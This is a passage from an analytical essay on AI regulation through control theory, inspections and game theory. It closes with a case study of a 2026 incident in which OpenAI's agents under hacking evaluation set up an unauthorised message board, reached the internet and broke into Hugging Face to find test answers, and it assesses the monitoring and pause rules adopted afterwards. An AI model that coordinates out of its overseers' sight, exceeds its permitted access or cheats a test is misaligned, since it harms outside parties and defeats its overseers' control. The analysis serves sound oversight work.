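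Designing for a range of possible systems protects a regulator that doesn't know exactly how the real system behaves, provided that the range includes it. A company trying to get round the rules is looking for behaviour outside that range.

An adaptive controller keeps estimating the system's equations and adjusts its corrections to match. A regulator that worked this way would detect within a few months that companies were trimming their models to stay below a threshold. But a company that expects this can behave well while the regulator is learning and change later. Adaptation by the governed system isn't always bad, as the learning agents in Itkin's simulation showed.

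### People who speak up

A company needs employees to carry out a deception, and any of them may report it. If 20 people know about a hidden safety problem and each has an independent 5% chance of telling the regulator, the chance that at least one does is 64%. If only three know, it falls to 14%. The chances aren't independent if everyone fears the same lawsuit or holds shares that would lose value, so legal protection and a confidential way to report are important. California's SB 53 gives some protection to employees who report serious risks.

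This sensor works for companies but is nearly useless for models, because people can't report what a model hides if no human has noticed it.

### Treating inspection as a game

Game theory starts from the assumption that control theory leaves out, which is that the other side reasons too. Suppose a company can save €10 million by skipping a safeguard and would pay a €40 million fine if caught. The regulator inspects a share p of companies and finds a missing safeguard in a share d of those inspections. Skipping the safeguard pays if:

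10 > p × d × 40

If inspections always find the problem, inspecting 25% of companies is enough to deter them. If inspections find it half the time, the regulator has to inspect 50%. If they find it less than 25% of the time, even inspecting every company won't deter them. An audit method that misses more problems as it ages can therefore stop deterring companies, even if the number of inspections stays the same.

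When every company complies, each inspection looks like a waste of money, so a regulator that decides case by case will be tempted to stop inspecting. If it does, companies will again benefit from cheating. The regulator should therefore commit publicly to a rate of inspection and choose the companies by lot.

The approach depends on knowing roughly how much a company gains from cheating and being able to fine it more than that. It suits models less well because they don't pay fines. The nearest thing to a penalty is retraining, which may teach a model to hide the behaviour.

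### The regulator as part of the system

Drawings of a control loop usually put the regulator outside the system it observes. In the 1970s the Austrian-American physicist Heinz von Foerster proposed a second-order cybernetics, which studies observers along with what they observe. A regulator's budget and its staff's friendships and hopes of future employment affect what it notices. The designer therefore also has to draw a loop around the regulator and ask who would detect that it had stopped monitoring.

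The best-known failure is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation designed mainly to benefit them. Capture can happen without bribes. Chiodo expects embedded auditors to get a badge and a desk, enjoy the Friday drinks and find it hard to criticise people who have become almost friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

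The first agreements contain some protection. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week assessment that was due to start in early December 2026. Transluce takes no payment, controls its own report, and will publish which requests for access OpenAI refused. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI. They also have the right to explain publicly what limited their work.

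But OpenAI approves Transluce's staff, decides whether to grant more access and can request redactions. Transluce also can't publish results about models that only OpenAI uses. Its unredacted findings go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. In the two-state model, this gives the public a sensor for public risk but not for internal risk.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors, since nobody forced the company to invite them, but finds that their access falls short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. Transluce hopes to return in early 2027 for a fuller assessment, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. A legal right of access would remove that dependence, as would a fund that all developers pay into and that assigns the auditors. Rotating auditors between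 companies weakens friendships, but an auditor who moves every year and needs three months to learn each company's systems spends a quarter of the time learning them.

### The case against managing risk by category

Some complexity theorists see a more basic problem than evasion. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) argues that risk-based rules such as the EU's AI Act fail because they assume that regulators can list harms in advance, trace each to a stable cause and reduce it from outside. According to Paz, a rule changes what companies do, and harm often moves somewhere less visible.

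Paz illustrates this with an invented case. A regulator requires bias audits for high-risk hiring software. Companies respond by splitting the software into a filter, a recommendation and a human review, each below the high-risk threshold. Each part looks acceptable on its own, but the discrimination comes from how they interact. Smaller firms that can't afford the paperwork leave the market.

Suppose the regulator requires a system to pass women at no less than 80% of the rate for equally qualified men. If each of three stages passes women at 90% of the men's rate, every stage meets the standard, but the whole process passes women at only 73% of the men's rate and fails it.

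Paz concludes that better risk models can't solve the problem, because risk belongs to the whole system's behaviour and not to any one product. The example doesn't support so strong a claim, because a regulator would catch the discrimination if it applied the same 80% standard to the final hiring decisions. Paz says the pattern is common but offers no documented case.

Paz's proposals are more useful than the diagnosis. Paz wants regulators to treat each rule as provisional, with a way to withdraw it, and to judge it by outcomes across the system, such as whether harm has moved elsewhere. Before adopting a rule, regulators would map who influences whom and simulate how companies might respond. A simulation can't predict exactly what a real company will do, but it is an easy way to discover that companies could avoid a threshold by splitting up whatever it measures. Much of this is feedback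 control under another name, and Paz's disagreement is with regulators who set a category once and stop measuring.

Kolt and colleagues, who also start from complexity theory, focus on how much evidence regulators should need before acting. They argue that the costs of waiting can multiply, while the costs of acting early usually just add up. Suppose an extra safeguard costs €2 million a month, or €12 million over six months. A failure would cost €10 million today, but that figure doubles every month as more services come to depend on the system, reaching €640 million after six months. If the safeguard would prevent the failure, it is worth adding now as long as the chance of failure is above 1.9%. If the cost of failure stayed at €10 million, the safeguard wouldn't be worthwhile even if failure were certain. Regulators should therefore consider how closely an AI system is connected to others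 when deciding how much proof to demand, and they may be right to act on interim test results.

They also favour open-ended standards over detailed rules that try to foresee every case. Such standards are harder to evade by staying just below a numerical threshold, but they give officials more discretion, which makes regulatory capture more damaging.

### Who may set the limits

Engineers can use control theory to calculate how quickly a regulator has to act to stay within a limit, but not to determine what the limit should be. Deciding whether a country should accept one serious AI incident a year or ten means weighing some people's safety against other people's medicines, jobs and convenience. In a democracy that choice belongs to people whom voters can remove, and engineers, auditors and companies have no special authority to make it.

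This conflicts with the demand for rules that adapt quickly. A regulator free to rewrite its limits whenever the evidence changes could gradually take over the legislature's role, or give way to the industry without anyone noticing. One compromise is to let the regulator adjust its limits within bounds set by statute. For example, a statute might set the 72-hour limit from the power-grid example, let the regulator vary it between 24 and 96 hours, and cancel each change after a year unless the legislature confirms it. This makes the decision accountable but not fair to everyone, because legislators are also open to lobbying and people in other countries who bear the same risks have no vote.

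Central banks already divide the work in a similar way. The British government sets the target for inflation and the Bank of England chooses the interest rate to meet it. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor has to explain in an open letter what went wrong and what the Bank will do about it. An AI regulator could be required to publish a similar letter whenever an essential variable passed its limit.

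## Applying the tests to the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to their test. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release drove most of the activity. OpenAI has published the times of the main events, many of them to the minute, and Hugging Face has published its own reconstruction. Few other cases are documented in enough detail to apply every test to both a company's loop and the public one.

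### Sixty-eight days from the first message to the alert

The dates in the table come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report that OpenAI released with it.

| Date | Event | Days since first message |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves an unauthorised message for other agents | 0 |
| Late May | One internal team sees an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | About 14 |
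| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the evaluation can continue | 46 |
| July 4 | The agents' activity causes an outage | 53 |
| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security incident | 54 |
| July 7 | Cybersecurity evaluations resume | 56 |
| July 10 | Agents find working credentials for Hugging Face accounts | 59 |
| July 11 | Agents first extract confidential data from Hugging Face | 60 |
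| July 13 | The intrusion into Hugging Face ends | 62 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | 65 |
| July 19 | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate and stop the evaluation | 68 |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion | 69 |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its involvement | 70 |

July 11 is the best date for the break-in itself. Hugging Face's record starts on July 9 because it includes the agents' preparations elsewhere.

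The alert that made OpenAI stop the evaluation came 68 days after the first message. Nobody noticed a problem for about the first 14 days, so perfect sensors would have shortened the delay by two weeks at most. For the other 54 days, almost 80% of the delay, at least one team inside the company knew part of what was happening.

OpenAI had two more chances before the break-in. The first was the alert of June 27, 14 days beforehand, when responders correctly traced the activity to agents using a shared service as a message board. The second was the security incident of July 5, six days beforehand, but the leaders handling it didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. Their staff repaired the service, evaluations resumed on July 7, and by the next day the agents had a new message board.

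OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, a phrase Axios also quoted in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In its shorter account, the company wrote "should have", and the dates support this stronger wording.

### The company's loop

OpenAI had set sensible limits. Many of the training runs allowed no internet access and no contact between agents, and a sensor can detect a breach of either rule. The boundary of its monitoring was weaker. OpenAI already had automated monitors reading the reasoning of its internal coding agents and of models in many training runs, but none of them covered these evaluations. The company most needed monitoring there, because the agents being tested for hacking had fewer safeguards than the models it sells.

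The company's staff had the power to stop the evaluation on June 27 and again on July 5, and stopping it would have been enough either time. They chose instead to let it run in June and to repair the damaged service in July, which removed the outage but not its cause. A body can therefore pass Ashby's test, by having an acceptable response to each incident, and still fail because its staff choose a different one.

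OpenAI's alert came eight days after the break-in at Hugging Face and six days after the intrusion there had ended, too late for any response to reduce the harm. In Manheim and Homewood's terms, OpenAI was by then practising oversight rather than control. The alert did help to end a second intrusion, into OpenAI's own systems. It arrived at 12:03 UTC on July 19. At 14:43, agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets. Staff began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert.

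The security signals were hard to interpret because agents in a hacking test are supposed to attack something. An alert about suspicious network activity could mean that the test was working or that the agents had gone outside it. The reasoning monitors could have helped distinguish the two cases. When OpenAI later ran these monitors on records of the incident, the monitors flagged the relevant activity very effectively.

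OpenAI had full power over its own models, so it passed the test for controllability, though it was slow to shut down all the models involved. Staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the responsible family of models by July 23. They then found another version of the model still in use and shut it down on July 29, ten days after the alert.

The worst failure was in communication between levels. One team's observations in late May didn't reach the people responsible for security incidents, and the June 27 alert went no further than the on-call staff. Under Beer's rule, an alert moves up a level if the problem outlasts a time limit. If the on-call staff had had a 24-hour limit to end the activity, leaders would have heard about it on June 28, 13 days before the break-in.

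A temporary automatic stop would also have been justified. Suppose a day's pause in the evaluation costs $100,000 and a break-in at another company costs $10 million. Pausing is then worthwhile if the chance of a break-in is above about 1%. By June 27, the responders had already confirmed that agents were communicating without permission.

Finally, the governed system changed while OpenAI waited. The company found that unauthorised communication had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the model responsible, and that training had rewarded some cases of cheating. The late correction therefore left a backlog of incidents and may also have given the models time to learn the behaviour that the company needed to stop.

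### The public loop

The public's first sensor was Hugging Face, the victim of the intrusion. On July 16, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion that the company had detected "earlier this week" and reported to law enforcement. Hugging Face had therefore noticed the agents at least three days before OpenAI's alert, although OpenAI was running them.

Hugging Face could see the attack but not its source. It didn't know which model the agents used, and criminals with a downloaded model might have left similar traces. On July 17, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face only as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. Three days later the companies compared findings. Both had found the same stolen credentials, and Hugging Face had also found the name of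 an OpenAI server.

A regulator with reports from both companies might have made this connection sooner. But the American reporting laws arguably didn't require OpenAI to report the incident.

Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) shows that the European Commission was discussing the hacks with both companies by August 1, the day before its enforcement powers began. Anthropic was involved because one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

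Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported the next public step on October 14. The Commission's Henna Virkkunen had told a summit in Dublin that the AI Office had sent requests for information about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models' use. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews report, adds that the Office had found the companies' voluntarily submitted documents insufficient. Neither account gives the date of the requests, but the Euronews report came 73 days after the powers began.

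Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in late August, about five weeks after the company's disclosure, and other states asked it to preserve documents. These officials enforce state law generally, so they didn't have to wait for an AI regulator to gain its powers.

By early December the EU still hadn't opened a formal case. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) cites a December 4 Bloomberg report that proceedings could begin that month or be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on December 6, 138 days after OpenAI's disclosure, that officials were still studying the companies' answers.

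A regulator doesn't have to act as fast as agents if the company stops them first. Its job is to correct the company's rules before the next generation of models makes them inadequate. For a gap that doubles every four months, the longest tolerable delay was about 5.8 months. Counted from July 21, that delay ends in mid-January 2027. If the case opens in January, the EU will have used nearly all of that time before ordering any correction. The companies' repairs make this delay less serious, but the companies chose those repairs themselves.

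The boundary of the public loop is also in dispute. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, although the Commission couldn't yet enforce them at the time of the incident. It is unclear whether they cover a model that escapes during testing. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers contest the Act's reach. The Act generally exempts testing before release, but an agent that breaks into another company has caused harm outside the laboratory, whatever its developer planned to do with the model. OpenAI's technical report also names a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which it distinguishes from the internal-only one, so the case may not depend entirely on unreleased models.

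Even if the Act applies, the EU's enforcement powers are poorly suited to the incident. An order to withdraw the responsible model from the market would have no effect because the model was never on the market, and OpenAI had locked away its weights before the EU's powers began. Fines and demands for information remain useful because they can change how the company treats its next internal model. None of these decisions needs to be automatic, since people can read the evidence before imposing a fine.

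The public loop also depends heavily on the company's own account. The security firm CrowdStrike helped OpenAI investigate, and METR and Redwood Research studied the models' behaviour and published a separate report. The AI Office's refusal to settle for volunteered documents was sensible, because a company can otherwise choose which evidence its regulator sees.

### The pause and its reasons

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It then checked each kind of work separately before resuming it. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the incident and early evidence that an upcoming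 model called Astra had reached a critical level of hacking ability.

OpenAI's two-week training pause was the first time it had paused parts of AI development over safety concerns, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI also told reporters that the new safeguards weren't a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident. Its policy already committed it to pausing development of a model with critical hacking ability, so the pause doesn't clearly show how OpenAI responds to an incident alone.

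If AI's abilities double every four months, they grow by about 8% in two weeks, so a pause of that length does little to slow progress. The pause was useful mainly because it gave staff time to secure the research systems and extend the monitoring. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold on August 26.

### From a concern to a pause in one hour

OpenAI's revised monitoring begins with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text it reads and writes. The detectors pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any readable reasoning. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after the system flags a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity.

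The second half-hour changes the default when people are unsure. On June 27, the evaluation continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. Under the new rule, a serious alert leads to a pause unless staff can show that it is mistaken. The June alert was correct, so it should have led to a pause if the monitor had put it in the most serious category.

Meeting the one-hour target would also have made a difference on July 19. The alert came at 12:03, so the hour would have ended at 13:03, 100 minutes before the agents read the stored secrets.

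For a harm that grows until somebody corrects it, the delay has to be shorter than about 1.44 doubling times. A one-hour loop therefore works only for harms that take at least about 42 minutes to double, and in practice it needs some margin.

This limit applies to corrections made in proportion to the problem, such as closing half of the remaining security holes every hour. A full stop removes the cause of the growth all at once and can't overcorrect in the same way. Suppose agents control one server and the number doubles every ten minutes. Proportional corrections with a one-hour delay would never catch up, but a full stop after an hour would end the growth at 64 servers. The designer must then decide whether 64 is tolerable and check that the stop reaches every agent, including any program the agents have left running on other people's computers.

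Stopping agents doesn't recover what they have already taken. On July 11, the agents shared live Hugging Face credentials 26 minutes after first extracting confidential data from the company. A one-hour control loop that started with the theft would have been too late to prevent this. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in, which would have left ample time to act. That estimate is encouraging but probably too optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring knowing what had happened.

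### How much agents can do in an hour

Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's count of about 17,600 recovered actions between 02:28 UTC on July 9 and 14:14 on July 13, an average of about 163 an hour over almost 108 hours. The daily breakdown in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* peaks at 7,677 actions on July 11, or about 320 an hour. A one-hour loop would have allowed roughly 160 to 320 recorded actions before a pause, and more in an unusually busy hour.

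These figures are best read as a minimum, because Hugging Face could count only the actions it recovered and the agents were also working elsewhere. One agent that takes a step every ten seconds takes 360 steps an hour, which is more than the hourly average on the busiest day, even though many agents took part. At that pace, 100 agents would take 36,000 steps an hour.

The number of actions also doesn't measure the harm. Most steps in an intrusion may fail or only gather information, while a single step can expose a password that opens dozens of systems. A company should measure how quickly agents gain access to new systems and use that rate to decide whether an hour is short enough.

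### What the monitoring covers now

SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that an earlier version of the monitoring already reviewed internal coding agents' sessions within 30 minutes of completion. If a session lasted three days, the review could come three days after the first sign of trouble. In five months, the system examined tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, many from deliberate tests by staff, and none at the highest level. This suggests that serious false alarms were rare in coding work, but it doesn't show what was happening in research that the system didn't cover.

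OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools after concluding on August 7 that the model might have critical hacking ability. The evaluations that led to the Hugging Face incident would fall under these rules. Work with less capable models might not, although OpenAI's stated goal is to cover all work in which a model has tools.

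The company estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers, though the figure varies widely. That gives a company racing to release its next model a constant reason to monitor less of the work, so an outside body should check the coverage regularly, not only after an incident.

OpenAI has also extended monitoring to customers' agents. Its *Misalignment monitoring* page describes a system that reviews the agents' reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation automatically. Whether the system covers a particular request depends on how the customer connects to the model and preserves the conversation. OpenAI warns that the system can miss problems and flag legitimate work, and advises customers to keep human approval for important actions.

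In August, the company still relied on people to respond to the most serious alerts in its own research. It was building a way to end evaluations automatically if the people it paged didn't respond, and it eventually aimed to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems.

### Results of the tests

The table gives the results for OpenAI before and after the repair, and for the public bodies that responded.

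| Test | OpenAI in July | OpenAI after the repair | Public bodies by December 6 | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Limits and boundary** | Failed: reasoning monitors left out these evaluations | Better: rules cover tool-using training and tests of the most capable models | In dispute: the AI Act may not cover unreleased models | Whether less capable models need the same monitoring |
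| **Enough responses** | Passed, but staff chose the wrong ones | Passed: a pause is the default for serious alerts | Better: talks in July, then formal powers from August 2 | Whether staff will pause work when a release is near |
| **Delay** | Failed: 68 days from first message to alert | Better: a target of one hour from concern to pause | Slow: no formal case after 138 days | How long the monitor takes to surface a concern |
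| **What the body can see** | Failed: nobody put the separate signs together | Better: monitors examine internal activity, reasoning and actions | Weak: officials depend largely on what companies provide | What share of new kinds of incident the monitors miss |
| **What the body can change** | Passed, but the last shutdown took ten days | Better: tools for faster shutdown in development | Weak for internal models, stronger for public ones | Whether one command can stop every version of a model |
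| **Passing problems up** | Failed: the signal from late May didn't reach security leaders | Better: clearer rules on escalation, still in development in August | Mixed: the EU and several states made separate inquiries | Whether an employee's concern travels as fast as an automatic alert |
| **Automatic action** | Failed: the evaluation ran until people stopped it | Partial: automatic alerts, but people decide on the pause | Not needed for fines or investigations | How many false alarms research work will produce |
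| **Adaptation** | Failed: agents had a new message board a day after evaluations resumed | Unproven: OpenAI is training models against the known behaviours | Partial: the AI Office asked for more than companies volunteered | Whether future models' reasoning will still reveal their plans |
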